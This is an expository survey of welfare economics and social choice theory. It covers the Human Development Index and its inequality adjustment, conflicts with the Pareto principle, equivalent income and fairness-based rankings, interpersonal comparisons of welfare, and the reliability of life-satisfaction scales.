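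| Country | Income per head | Life expectancy | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | $800 | 55 | $86 | $49 |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $408 | $355 |
| Nepal | $4,726 | 70.4 | $507 | $376 |
| Rich country | $60,000 | 80 | $6,433 | $6,750 |

A year of life is worth fewer dollars in a poor country, as one would expect, because each dollar does more there. Under the arithmetic mean, a year is worth about 11 per cent of income everywhere, but under the geometric mean it is worth 11 per cent in the rich country and only 6 per cent in the poor one. Ravallion objected that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still see its HDI rise if its economy grew a little. He also thought that the HDI valued schooling far too highly. In Benin, one more year of adult schooling counts as much as about 3.4 more years of life.

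Any index that ranks countries by life expectancy and income must imply some rate of exchange between them, and UNDP has to be willing to defend the one the HDI uses. This is true even though a defender can fairly say that the HDI measures capabilities and that nobody should use it to put a price on life.

The HDI also uses national averages, so it doesn't depend on how health, schooling and income are distributed within a country. The inequality-adjusted version multiplies each of the three indices by one minus an Atkinson measure of inequality with an aversion parameter of 1. For Nepal, the measures are 0.150 for life expectancy, 0.398 for education and 0.319 for income. They reduce the three indices to 0.659, 0.320 and 0.397, which lowers the HDI from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of 29.7 per cent. This Atkinson measure uses a geometric mean, which is zero if anyone has no schooling, so UNDP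 adds one year to everyone's schooling before it measures inequality in education.

UNDP's inequality adjustment severely reduces Nepal's income index. An Atkinson ordering of incomes would replace the country's average income with the equally distributed equivalent, about $3,220, which has an index of 0.524. UNDP measures inequality in incomes themselves but applies the result to an index based on their logarithms, which lowers the income index to 0.397.

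Since each dimension is adjusted separately, the index doesn't reflect whether the same people are deprived in all of them. Suppose that in one society person 1 has 0.9 for both health and schooling and person 2 has 0.1 for both, while in another each has 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The adjusted index is the same for both societies, although person 2 in the first is much worse off than anyone in the second. UNDP calls this the method's main disadvantage, and notes that avoiding it would require data on all three dimensions from a single survey in each country. Even with such data, taking the geometric mean of each person's two numbers and then the geometric mean over people would give both societies 0.3. We would need a different rule, such as leximin applied to each person's index.

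### When everyone prefers the alternative

Sen's formal framework allows indices like these because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers noted, the numbers in a profile need not measure welfare. All the theorems still hold, but the conditions mean something different. Strong Pareto now requires ranking one alternative above another if someone has a higher index in it and no one has a lower one, whatever people prefer.

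Suppose each person's index is the product of their health and schooling scores, but their welfare is the sum of the two. If everyone scores 5 on both, each person's welfare is 10 and their index is 25. If everyone scores 7.1 on health and 3.1 on schooling, each person's welfare is 10.2 but their index is about 22. A planner who maximizes the index will choose the first option, although the second is better for everyone.

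Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argued that every rule that uses information other than welfare violates the Pareto principle. Their short argument concerns rules that assign a number to each state of affairs.

1. If the rule does not depend on welfare alone, there are two states, x and y, in which everyone is equally well off but x gets a higher number than y.
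2. Change y by giving everyone a little more of some good that they all want. Call the result z. Everyone is better off in z than in y, and so better off in z than in x.
3. Suppose that the rule's number changes continuously with the amount of this good. If the extra amount is small enough, z still gets a lower number than x.

In the example, x gives (5, 5), y gives (7, 3) and z gives (7.1, 3.1). The rule ranks x above z, although everyone is better off in z. Kaplow and Shavell had in mind principles such as making the punishment fit the crime, as well as the view that policy should be based on capabilities instead of utilities.

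When people's preferences differ, the conflict extends to a mild egalitarian principle that uses no index. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that a version of the Pigou–Dalton principle for bundles of goods conflicts with the Pareto principle. Their version counts it as an improvement if someone who has more of every good gives some of each to another person and still has more. The two principles conflict, for example, when there are two goods and person 1's welfare is twice her amount of the first plus her amount of the second, while person 2's weights are reversed.

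1. Start with (3, 6) for person 1 and (2, 5) for person 2. Person 1 gives a quarter of a unit of each good to person 2. This is an improvement, and gives (2.75, 5.75) and (2.25, 5.25).
2. Replace these bundles with (4.75, 1.75) for person 1 and (6.25, 3.25) for person 2. Both people are exactly as well off as before, so this is equally good by Pareto indifference.
3. Person 2 now has more of both goods and gives person 1 a quarter of a unit of each. This is another improvement, and gives (5, 2) and (6, 3).

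The final state should be better than the first. But each person's welfare is 12 in both, so by Pareto indifference they are equally good.

One way out is to drop the assumption of continuity. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, suggests adding a principle of fairness to a welfarist rule as a tiebreaker. Such a rule can rank (5, 5) for everyone above (7, 3) for everyone, but puts (7.1, 3.1) above both, so it never goes against a unanimous preference. Chang's own theories also drop independence and give fairness more weight than a tiebreaker, but let people waive their claims to it.

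Chang illustrates this with Sen's example of a prude and a lewd man who disagree about who should read a book. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If the only options are that the prude reads it or nobody does, Chang thinks the prude has a right not to read it. If the lewd man can read it too, the fair result is that the lewd man reads it, but both men prefer that the prude read it, so the prude can waive his right. The ranking of two options thus depends on whether a third is available. Kaplow and Shavell call such violations of independence absurd, while Chang sees them as a consequence of taking waivable rights seriously.

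In a comment on Kaplow and Shavell's article, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the result for a single utility profile. But they pointed out that welfarism, as social choice theorists understand it, also requires the same ordering of welfare vectors for every profile, and that this needs further assumptions such as independence.

The difference matters for the disabled person and the claret drinker. Suppose that a planner maximizes a weighted sum of welfare, and gives person 2's welfare a weight of 4 if he has a disability and 1 if he has an expensive taste. He then receives 80 units of income in the first case and 20 in the second. In each case the ranking depends only on the two people's welfare and satisfies strong Pareto, yet the reason for person 2's low welfare affects the result. Saez and Stantcheva (2016) proposed a similar approach to taxation, with weights that can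 reflect fairness as well as welfare. Sher (2021) argues that their approach runs into problems, even though it appears compatible with the Pareto principle.

Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply with the same title, agreed with Fleurbaey and his coauthors but considered the point irrelevant to their own purpose. They wrote that the principles they were attacking require a single society to use facts other than welfare when it compares its own options. For example, an official who believes that punishments should fit crimes is not indifferent between two legal systems just because everyone is equally well off under both.

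Someone who judges policies by primary goods or capabilities can also question whether unanimous preferences should settle the choice. Deprived people who have come to want little may all prefer a policy that leaves them less healthy, and the adaptation argument gives a planner a reason to override them. This reply works only if the utility numbers represent preferences. If they represent how well off people really are, already corrected for adaptation, a planner who follows an index of primary goods or capabilities would have to accept making everyone worse off for the sake of goods or opportunities that do them less good.

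## Ranking allocations without comparing utilities

A planner can avoid overriding everyone's preferences by valuing each person's goods as that person does, instead of using a common index. In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet develop this idea into a way of ranking all allocations. They need to know only how each person ranks bundles of goods, such as combinations of income and health. They compare people's *indifference curves*, without using utility numbers or comparing one person's utility with another's. A person's indifference curve contains all the bundles that she finds exactly as good as the one she has.

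### Dropping half of Arrow's condition

Arrow's version of independence requires the social ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how people rank those two. Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, splits this condition into ordinal non-comparability and Sen's version of independence. Dictatorship follows only if we impose both. Sen gave up non-comparability. Fleurbaey and Maniquet keep it and weaken Sen's independence, so that the ranking of two allocations may also depend on the indifference curves through the bundles that people receive in them.

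Fleurbaey gives an example with two goods and two people, Ann and Brian.

| | Allocation x | Allocation y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's bundle | (4, 6) | (5, 7) |
| Brian's bundle | (7, 5) | (6, 4) |
| Ann's utility | 20 | 24 |
| Brian's utility | 24 | 20 |

If we look only at the utilities and treat the two people alike, x and y are equally good. But these utilities fit more than one set of preferences. Suppose first that a unit of good 2 is worth three units of good 1 to both people. Then each finds the two bundles in x equally good, but in y Brian would rather have Ann's bundle, which is a reason to prefer x. Now suppose that a unit of good 1 is worth three units of good 2 to both. Then neither envies the other in y, but Ann envies Brian in x, so y seems fairer. In both cases Ann prefers y and Brian prefers x, so a rule of Arrow's type must rank x and y the same way both times.

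Elisha Pazner proposed a rule in 1979 that distinguishes the two cases. For each person, we find the fraction of society's total resources that she would find as good as her own bundle, and we rank allocations by the smallest of these fractions. The total here is (11, 11). In the first case, Ann's and Brian's bundles in x are each as good as half the total. In y, Ann's is as good as 59 per cent and Brian's as 41 per cent, so x ranks higher. In the second case, the percentages are 41 and 59 in x and 50 each in y, so y ranks higher. Pazner and David Schmeidler called an allocation *egalitarian-equivalent* if everyone finds some single bundle as good as her own. In the first case, x is egalitarian-equivalent because Ann and Brian each find (5.5, 5.5) as good as their own bundle.

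Applying any increasing function to Ann's utility numbers doesn't change her fraction, so the rule satisfies ordinal non-comparability. It also respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Any bundle might lie on someone's indifference curve, so the ranking can depend on people's preferences over all bundles. The earlier argument that a third alternative doesn't help therefore isn't an obstacle.

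Pazner's rule also depends on how much of each good is available, and Fleurbaey explains why this kind of dependence is hard to avoid. Suppose Ann and Brian are sharing bread, and giving them 10 and 8 loaves is better than 12 and 6. Ann finds 10 loaves as good as 6 bottles of water, and 12 loaves as good as 8 bottles. Brian finds 8 loaves as good as 12 bottles, and 6 loaves as good as 10. If rankings do not depend on what is available, this one still holds when there is also water. By Pareto indifference, giving Ann 6 bottles and Brian 12 is then better than giving them 8 and 10. This also holds when there is only water, although 8 and 10 is the more equal division.

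Fleurbaey concludes that a rule based only on ordinal preferences must depend either on what is available or on how people rank alternatives that are not available. Otherwise, Arrow's theorem applies again. Pazner's rule depends on what is available. Replacing total resources with a fixed reference bundle would make it depend instead on how people rank unavailable alternatives.

### Why disregard utility levels?

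Fleurbaey thinks the best reason to use only ordinal preferences is ethical. We can respect what people want and still regard the satisfaction they get from it as their own business, much as Dworkin does in his theory of equal resources. This approach treats expensive tastes and disabilities differently. Adler and Decancq point out that if all the goods are for sale and we value them at market prices, a measure based on ordinal preferences is just a person's income, so someone who needs claret to be happy has no claim to more. But health is not for sale, and if a person with a disability would give up 30 of his 65 units of income to be rid of it, he is as well off as a healthy person with 35.

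This comparison uses *equivalent income*, the income that, together with a reference level of health, a person would find exactly as good as her actual situation. As Adler and Decancq explain, it equals her actual income minus what she would pay to have the reference level of health. Schokkaert, van De Voorde and colleagues (2017) measured equivalent incomes in a representative French survey that asked people about such payments.

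### Two people with different incomes, health and preferences

Suppose we label states of health with numbers up to 1, which is full health. Person 1 has an income of £40,000 and health of 0.5, and person 2 has an income of £20,000 and health of 0.8. Person 1 cares more about health than person 2 does. She finds two situations equally good if income times the square of health is the same in both, while person 2 finds them equally good if income times health is the same.

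1. For person 1, 40,000 × 0.5² = 10,000. In full health, an income of £10,000 gives the same result, so this is her equivalent income. She would pay £30,000 to be healthy.
2. For person 2, 20,000 × 0.8 = 16,000, so his equivalent income is £16,000. He would pay £4,000 to be healthy.

Person 1 is therefore worse off, although she has twice the income.

A government can either treat person 1, which improves her health to 0.6, or give person 2 a grant of £4,000. The treatment raises her equivalent income to 40,000 × 0.6² = £14,400. The grant raises his to 24,000 × 0.8 = £19,200. The table shows these results and those for a reference health level of 0.5, which we get by dividing person 1's numbers by 0.5² and person 2's by 0.5.

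| Reference health | Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treatment | £14,400 | £16,000 | £14,400 |
| 1 | Grant | £10,000 | £19,200 | £10,000 |
| 0.5 | Treatment | £57,600 | £32,000 | £32,000 |
| 0.5 | Grant | £40,000 | £38,400 | £38,400 |

If we rank by the worse off, the treatment is better when the reference is full health, and the grant is better when it is 0.5. The ranking reverses at a reference of 0.625. Both people find their original situation as good as £25,600 with health of 0.625, so their original indifference curves cross there. Above that level, person 1 needs less income than person 2 to be as well off as in their original situations, and below it she needs more.

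If the curves did not cross, every reference would give the same answer about who is worse off. In *Well being measurement and fairness*, Fleurbaey uses the name *nested-contour principle* for the claim that one person is better off than another if her indifference curve lies above his everywhere, even if their preferences differ. He states that a measure of well-being satisfies this principle exactly when it is an increasing function of indifference curves, and that subjective well-being measures don't satisfy it. Ann and Brian had the same preferences in each case, so their curves could not cross and the choice of reference made no difference.

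### Objections to the reference

When indifference curves do cross, people's preferences don't determine which reference to use. Adler and Decancq accept that this is an ethical choice, and report an argument by Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert for full health. If nobody has health problems, it seems reasonable to compare people by income alone, whatever they think about health. We could not do this with a reference of 0.5. Two healthy people with incomes of £20,000 would have equivalent incomes of £80,000 if their preferences were like person 1's and £40,000 if they were like person 2's, so we would count one as twice as well off just because she cares more about the health they both have. We would also have to compare sick people with health of 0.5 by income alone, however much each of them minded being sick. The argument is persuasive for health, but other goods may have no obvious best level.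 For leisure, Adler and Decancq mention a proposal to use each person's preferred amount.

A second objection is that people who care less about a good count as less badly off without it. Suppose someone has an income of £20,000 and health of 0.5. Measured from full health, her equivalent income is £5,000 if her preferences are like person 1's, £10,000 if they are like person 2's and £20,000 if she doesn't care about health. In the last case, she has no more claim to help than a healthy person with the same income. This looks like the problem of the widows near Calcutta, who rarely complained about their health.

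Adler and Decancq reply that a planner who ignored a person's preferences would be substituting his judgment about her life for hers. He may first correct preferences that rest on misinformation or inconsistency. Equivalent income also doesn't depend on how content people are. A cheerful widow who would give up half her income to be healthy has an equivalent income of half her actual income. If she has got so used to illness that she would pay nothing to be healthy, her illness no longer counts, but her poverty still does, because her equivalent income is never higher than her actual income when the reference is full health. The reply is weaker for someone who is neither poor nor misinformed but has given up hope of recovering.

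Other critics think indifference curves contain too little information. Two people can have the same indifference curves but different attitudes to risk, and equivalent income treats them as equally well off whenever they have the same income and health. Adler prefers people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because he thinks a theory of well-being should also tell people which gambles are in their interest. Defenders of equivalent income answer that the lives being compared no longer involve any uncertainty, so attitudes to risk don't matter.

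People disagree about what makes a life worth living, and Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022) point out in *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living* that equivalent income can rank someone whose life is not worth living above someone whose life is. They suggest subtracting an income threshold from each person's equivalent income. Suppose one person has an equivalent income of £12,000 and a threshold of £15,000, while another has an equivalent income of £10,000 and a threshold of £5,000. The first has the higher equivalent income but is £3,000 below her threshold, while the second is £5,000 above his.

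### Does the rule have to favor the worst off?

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson objected in 1988 to a closely related measure, the income a person would need at reference prices to be as well off as she is. They showed that a moderately egalitarian rule applied to this measure may reject transfers from richer to poorer people.

The same thing can happen with equivalent income. Measured from full health, person 2 is better off than person 1, with an equivalent income of £16,000 compared with her £10,000. If he gives her £1,000, his equivalent income falls by £800 to £15,200, but hers rises by only £250 to £10,250, because she is so ill that extra income does little for her. Both the sum and the product of their equivalent incomes fall, so the transfer is worse under utilitarianism and the Nash product but better under leximin.

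Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that we should not use the measure. Adler and Decancq report that Fleurbaey and Maniquet drew the opposite conclusion and saw the result as a reason to adopt maximin or leximin. Others have questioned whether all such transfers are desirable, since they can take a lot from someone who values the goods and give little to someone who doesn't. It is hard to insist on the transfer in this case because it goes to the person with the higher income and barely helps her.

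Piacquadio uses a weaker principle to support a rule less extreme than maximin. The principle approves transfers of several goods from richer to poorer people only if both have the same preferences. Together with efficiency, continuity, separability and conditions that treat people alike, it implies ranking allocations by the sum of well-being indices that represent each person's preferences and are comparable between people. Building a fair ranking from ordinal preferences therefore doesn't commit us to maximin.

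### What these rules compare

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) conclude from this work that the usual interpretation of Arrow's theorem is wrong, because fair rules don't need a comparable measure of subjective utility. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, agrees but thinks that interpretation contains an important truth. These rules avoid comparing people's welfare by comparing something else about them.

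Some facts about a person's preferences stay the same whichever utility numbers we use to represent them. Examples are how many options she ranks below a given one (which the Borda count uses), what fraction of society's resources she would accept in place of her bundle, and how much income in full health she would find as good as her situation. We can compare these numbers between people, but we can't calculate them from a person's preference between two alternatives alone. For person 1, we had to know that she finds £10,000 in full health as good as her actual situation, even though neither policy offers it. So in Baccelli's view, relaxing independence opens a way out of Arrow's theorem only because it allows comparisons that independence had ruled out.

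He supports this with a proof for rules that first calculate such an index for each person and then use only its values in the two alternatives. If the rule may not compare the index between people, its ranking must stay the same when we apply a separate increasing function to each person's values. In the example, we could then replace person 1's £14,400 and £10,000 with any other two numbers in the same order, and do the same with person 2's £16,000 and £19,200. The rule can then use only the fact that person 1 prefers the treatment and person 2 prefers the grant. This is the information that Arrow allowed, so with weak Pareto the rule must be dictatorial. To avoid dictatorship, the rule has to compare the index between people, for example by comparing its levels, as maximin does, or its gains and losses, as a sum does.

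Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had anticipated a claim of this kind in 2004. They granted that social choice may need comparisons of *something*, but thought that this "may not be very profound", since even choosing a dictator involves comparing people in some way. Baccelli replies that the claim is more informative than that, because once we exclude dictators, a rule can't rely on people's names alone and has to compare facts about their welfare or their preferences. He also thinks the claim describes the possibilities better than a choice between giving up independence and giving up non-comparability. On his account, the Nash product gives up neither when welfare is positive, but it still compares welfare because it relies on proportional gains.

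It is less clear whether equivalent income measures welfare. In his 2003 paper, Fleurbaey describes indices like Pazner's as measuring how much a person values her resources, not how satisfied she is. In later work, he and Maniquet call what they construct indices of well-being. The choice of word doesn't change the ranking in the two-person example. A planner who uses full health as the reference treats person 1 as worse off whether she calls the £10,000 welfare or resources, and someone who prefers a reference of 0.5 will disagree either way.

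## Can welfare be compared between people?

Utilitarians, prioritarians and defenders of leximin have to compare people's welfare, which a planner can avoid by using equivalent income. The theorems only show what follows if these comparisons are sound. Economists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether any such comparison can be sound.

### The sceptical case

Suppose person 1 feels everything ten times as strongly as the table of three policies shows. She would still make the same choices and accept the same gambles. She would probably also describe her life in the same words, since she can't compare her feelings with anyone else's. Yet multiplying her numbers by 10 reverses the ranking of the policies by total welfare, as we saw. A utilitarian's advice can therefore depend on a difference that nobody can observe.

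In 1938 Robbins retold a story in which an official explained Bentham's principles to a Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the claim, but he did not see how to refute it by the methods that settle other questions of fact. Arrow went further in 1951 and held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. In a later interview, which Caradonna and Raines quote, he said that he would like to be a utilitarian but had nowhere to get the utilities from: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

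Robbins's position is milder than Arrow's. According to *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010), Robbins thought comparisons of welfare between people were "purely normative" but accepted that normative analysis had an important role in economics. On this view, a government could treat its citizens as equally capable of happiness, as long as economists did not present this as an empirical finding. If Arrow was right, that assumption would have no meaning.

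Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if two people are alike in every way we can observe, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them, such as one feeling ten times as much as the other without showing it. This argument helps less with real people, who differ in temperament, upbringing and behavior, because we still have to judge how much each difference matters for welfare.

Pivato's reply starts from comparisons within one life. People judge that they have been happier since they left a job. They also choose educations, therapies and drugs that will change what they want and how they feel, and to choose well they must compare the welfare of psychologically different future selves. If these comparisons make sense, it is hard to see why comparisons with a similar stranger would not. A sceptic can say that memory connects a person to her past self and not to a stranger, but she has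 no memories of her future selves either.

### Putting oneself in another's place

One proposed basis for comparing welfare between people is a judgment such as "it would be better to be person 2 under policy C than person 1 under policy A." Arrow called this "extended sympathy" and came to take it seriously. The observer has to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as his circumstances. If she prefers beer and imagines a claret drinker's dinner without also imagining his taste for claret, she is comparing the dinners rather than the welfare each person gets from them.

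With three people and three policies, there are nine positions, each of which is being a particular person under a particular policy. An observer who can rank all nine has level comparability. If she can also rank gambles over positions, such as an even chance of being person 1 or person 3 under policy A, and her rankings obey expected utility theory, her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities give her cardinal full comparability. Harsanyi's impartial observer ranks gambles of this kind.

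But two observers can respect everyone's own preferences and still rank the positions differently. Suppose the first uses the numbers in the table of policies, and the second adds 10 to all of person 1's numbers, thinking she has a happier temperament. Both agree that person 1 prefers C to B and B to A. Leximin puts C first with the first observer's numbers and A first with the second's.

Harsanyi thought such disagreements would disappear with enough knowledge. People's preferences differ because of their biology and upbringing, he argued, so if we include these causes in the description of each position, everyone will rank the positions alike. John Broome objected in 1993 that a cause of a preference is not one of the things the preference is about. If a monk and a banker each prefer their own kind of life, learning what caused the monk's preference gives the banker no reason to share it.

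Pivato makes the weaker assumption that each person can compare welfare accurately only with people psychologically close to her. He shows how to combine these local comparisons into a larger system if they are consistent. That system may leave many pairs of positions unranked, so it gives level comparability only for some pairs.

### Giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, then adds the results. It can be justified by claiming that the difference in welfare between worst and best is equally large for everyone. If we can use gambles to place the other outcomes in between, this claim gives unit comparability, which is all the sum needs. A stronger justification also claims that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad. This gives cardinal full comparability, so leximin can use the numbers too. On this scale, policy A scores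 (0, 1, 1), B about (0.75, 0.6, 0.36) and C (1, 0, 0), so the sum ranks A first and leximin ranks B first.

Both claims look false when there are few options. Suppose two colleagues must choose between white and green paint for their office. One slightly prefers green, but green paint gives the other asthma. Relative utilitarianism assigns 1 to each person's preferred color and 0 to the other, so it ranks the two colors equally.

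If we add much better and much worse outcomes to the list, such as great wealth and a painful death, the preference for green becomes a tiny fraction of the range and the asthma a larger fraction, so white wins. But we still have to assume that the distance from the worst imaginable outcome to the best is the same for everyone, and Robbins's Brahmin would say that his was ten times as long.

Some people instead defend the rule as a way of giving everyone an equal say. Equal ranges then resemble equal votes, and nobody needs to believe that the paint matters equally to both colleagues. This avoids the sceptic's objection but makes the tie much harder to defend, since we know that one colleague has far more at stake.

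### A range of exchange rates

Sen argued in 1970 that comparisons of welfare between people can be partial, lying between exact comparison and none. He gave the example of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, which we can answer without knowing an exact rate between Nero's units of welfare and theirs. Sen therefore let the rate vary within limits and ranked one alternative above another only if its weighted sum of welfare was higher at every rate allowed.

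In our example, suppose that one unit of any person's welfare is worth between half a unit and two units of any other person's. Moving from A to B raises person 1's welfare by 3 and lowers the others' by 2 and 7. At the rate most favorable to B, person 1's units count double, so her gain is worth 6 against losses of 9. A is therefore better than B at every permitted rate. The table repeats the calculation for wider limits.

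| One person's unit is worth at most | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of another's | A | A | B |
| 3.5 of another's | Undecided | A | B |
| 5 of another's | Undecided | Undecided | B |
| 10 of another's | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The Pareto comparison ranks none of these pairs, because person 1 always disagrees with the other two. The first limit gives the complete utilitarian ranking, even though the rate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

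Partial comparability limits the rates at which one person's welfare units can be converted into another's. It lies between cardinal non-comparability and unit comparability, and no invariance axiom can express it. If we required the ranking to stay the same whenever we doubled person 1's numbers, we could double them again, and after enough steps every rate would be allowed, which is non-comparability. Sen's method instead starts from one profile, ranks the alternatives at each permitted rate and keeps only the rankings that hold at all of them.

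*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2009) applies a similar idea to levels. A healthy person living safely among friends is better off than someone dying of hemorrhagic fever, though we may not know which of two healthy people is happier. Suppose we trust comparisons between different people's levels only when they differ by more than 3. Everyone in C, at 5, is clearly better off than person 1 in A, at 1, so maximin ranks C above A. It also ranks B above A, because person 1 is better off in B and the other two are far above her level in A. But it can't rank B against C, because 4 and 5 are too close.

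Pivato gives two possible explanations for the gaps in such a ranking. There may be a true complete ranking that we don't know, in which case a planner could reasonably assign probabilities to the possible rates and choose the policy with the highest expected total. Or there may be no fact about how the unranked pairs compare, in which case more research would not help. Either way, he thinks rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

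### Measuring utility by a common transfer

Caradonna and Raines look for a unit of comparison that doesn't depend on people's mental states. Suppose two selfish people have incomes of £10,000 and £40,000, and a transfer gives each of them an extra pound. If we use income as each person's utility, the transfer raises both utilities by the same amount, whatever their starting incomes. Caradonna and Raines call utilities comparable when some common transfer raises them equally from every starting point.

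The transfer must meet a few conditions. Adding two amounts in succession must have the same effect as adding their total at once. Everyone must prefer more of it to less. Adding the same amount to two alternatives must never reverse anyone's preference between them. Caradonna and Raines prove that, under these conditions, each person's preferences and the choice of transfer fix her utility function up to a constant. The transfer doesn't determine where anyone's zero lies, so the result is unit comparability.

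They then consider a planner who ranks alternatives only when the utilities are comparable in this sense, and uses only what the transfer measures. If the planner otherwise accepts Arrow's axioms, with strong Pareto and with anonymity in place of the ban on dictators, she must rank alternatives by the sum of utilities. The proof follows d'Aspremont and Gevers's argument for the sum, but has to show that the argument still works when the rule doesn't have to accept every possible profile.

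The difficulty is that more than one transfer can qualify. In the example, we could raise both incomes by the same percentage instead of the same number of pounds, and the utilities that rise equally would then be the logarithms of income. Suppose a policy gives the poorer person £1,000 and costs the richer one £2,000. The sum of incomes falls, but the sum of logarithms rises by about 0.04. Each person's preferences are the same in both calculations, since each wants more income.

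The same happens with gambles. Suppose two people will both receive the same prize, and they must choose between £100 for certain and a gamble that pays either £400 or nothing. Person 1's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of the prize, and person 2's is the prize itself. Person 1 prefers the gamble if the chance of £400 is above 50 per cent, and person 2 prefers it if the chance is above 25 per cent. The table shows when each rule selects the gamble.

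| Common transfer | Resulting rule | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shift probability from £0 to £100 | Sum of utilities, with £100 worth 1 to each person | 33.3% |
| Raise the probabilities of £100 and £400 by the same proportion | Nash product, measured from £0 | 35.4% |
| Shift probability from £0 to £400 | Relative utilitarianism | 37.5% |

Harsanyi's weighted sum, the Nash product and relative utilitarianism thus all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, every common unit for expected utility preferences is a shift of probability like those in the first and third rows, a proportional change like the one in the second, or a mixture of the two. This rules out square roots of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, for instance. They see the result as an answer to the complaint that Harsanyi's choice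 of utilities was arbitrary.

In the two-person example, the restriction is only a partial answer. A transfer that also moves probability between £100 and £400 can put the threshold anywhere between 25 and 50 per cent, the whole range over which the two people disagree. The restriction is stronger in a large society because, with three prizes, a shift of probability has only one free ratio, and that ratio fixes the weights of a million people at once. Caradonna and Raines agree that a planner needs further economic or ethical reasons to choose among the units.

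Sometimes there is no common unit, as when three selfish people divide a cake of fixed size. No transfer benefits all of them, so none can serve as a measure. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their utilities show what people feel. Their utilities can be added, unlike the preference orderings in Arrow's framework, but they don't settle the Brahmin's claim to a greater capacity for happiness, which Robbins thought could not be tested by observation. Someone who adopts the pound as the unit and gives everyone's units equal weight has decided to count a pound to a millionaire as much as a pound to a pauper.

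### Life-satisfaction surveys

Surveys ask people directly about their welfare, for instance how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. If everyone used the same evenly spaced scale, the answers would give cardinal full comparability. If everyone used the same scale but its steps were uneven, they would give level comparability. If people's scales started at different points but had steps of the same size, they would give unit comparability. If both the starting points and the step sizes differed, the answers would not allow comparisons between people.

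Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that surveys generally cannot show even which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose 10 per cent of group 1 are "not too happy", 70 per cent "pretty happy" and 20 per cent "very happy", and the figures for group 2 are 20, 45 and 35. If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, group 2 has the higher average, 1.15 to 1.10. If we score them 0, 1.5 and 2, group 1 does, 1.45 to about 1.38. People who give the same answer may also differ in happiness. We could be sure that one group is happier on average only if, among other conditions, nobody in it chose the lowest answer and nobody in the other group chose the highest.

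Researchers usually get around this by assuming that happiness is normally distributed in each group. Bond and Lang show that the resulting ranking holds on every other scale only if the groups' variances are exactly equal. They reversed the main result in all nine areas of research they examined, including Richard Easterlin's finding that Americans did not become happier as their country grew richer. In their empirical appendix (Bond and Lang 2018), the apparent fall in happiness disappears on a scale skewed about half as strongly as the US income distribution, but in the opposite direction. A statistically significant rise requires a stronger skew than that of US wealth. Wherever the data allowed a test, they also rejected the assumption that different groups report their happiness in the same way.

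If everyone shares the same uneven scale, the unevenness can change which group has the higher average but not which has the higher median, because the median depends only on the order of the levels. The main reply is that not every scale is equally plausible. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers from 0 to 10 on a line, spaced as they had understood them when rating their own lives. They scored each person's spacing from 0 for equal steps to 1 for a scale with a single jump. After they dropped people who failed checks and corrected for low effort, the average was 0.17. About 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal. The sliders started in random positions, which would score about 0.3 on average, so the typical departure from equal steps is modest but not trivial.

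Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalyzed 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals. Changing the spacing between survey answers while keeping their order can reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of the estimates. If the change may be no larger than the average departure from equal spacing that they measured, the share falls to 25 per cent, and it is close to zero for the papers' main findings that were significant at the 5 per cent level. But the relative size of effects, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, varies substantially even with plausible spacing. This matters for utilitarians, who need to know the size of gains as well as their direction.

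Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiment concerns the spacing within each person's scale and doesn't show whether one person's 6 means the same as another's. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues studied this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), using questions that have the same correct answer for everybody, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Their 3,358 respondents, a diverse but unrepresentative group of online workers, also rated their own lives on this scale. People who gave high numbers to the circles and other test items tended to rate their lives highly too.

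Apart from random errors, each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of everybody else's. Two numbers therefore describe how someone uses the scale: one shifts her answers up or down, and the other stretches them. These are the constants aᵢ and bᵢ of cardinal non-comparability. Suppose the average respondent rates two circles 40 and 80, and person 1 rates them 50 and 70. Her answers equal 30 plus half the average answer, so if she rates her life at 65, that corresponds to 70 on the average scale. She counts as better off than someone who uses the scale like the average respondent and answers 68, although her number is lower.

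With only a few test questions, such a correction is too noisy to use for individuals, so Benjamin and colleagues corrected averages, variances and correlations instead. Removing response errors and differences in scale use cut the variance in well-being by more than half, so raw answers greatly overstate inequality in well-being. The relation between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income hardly changed, but several results for anxiety did. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all kinds of question, so tests with circles miss the rest. Anyone who pools ratings from different people has to deal with differences in scale use, including developers who train AI systems on human ratings.

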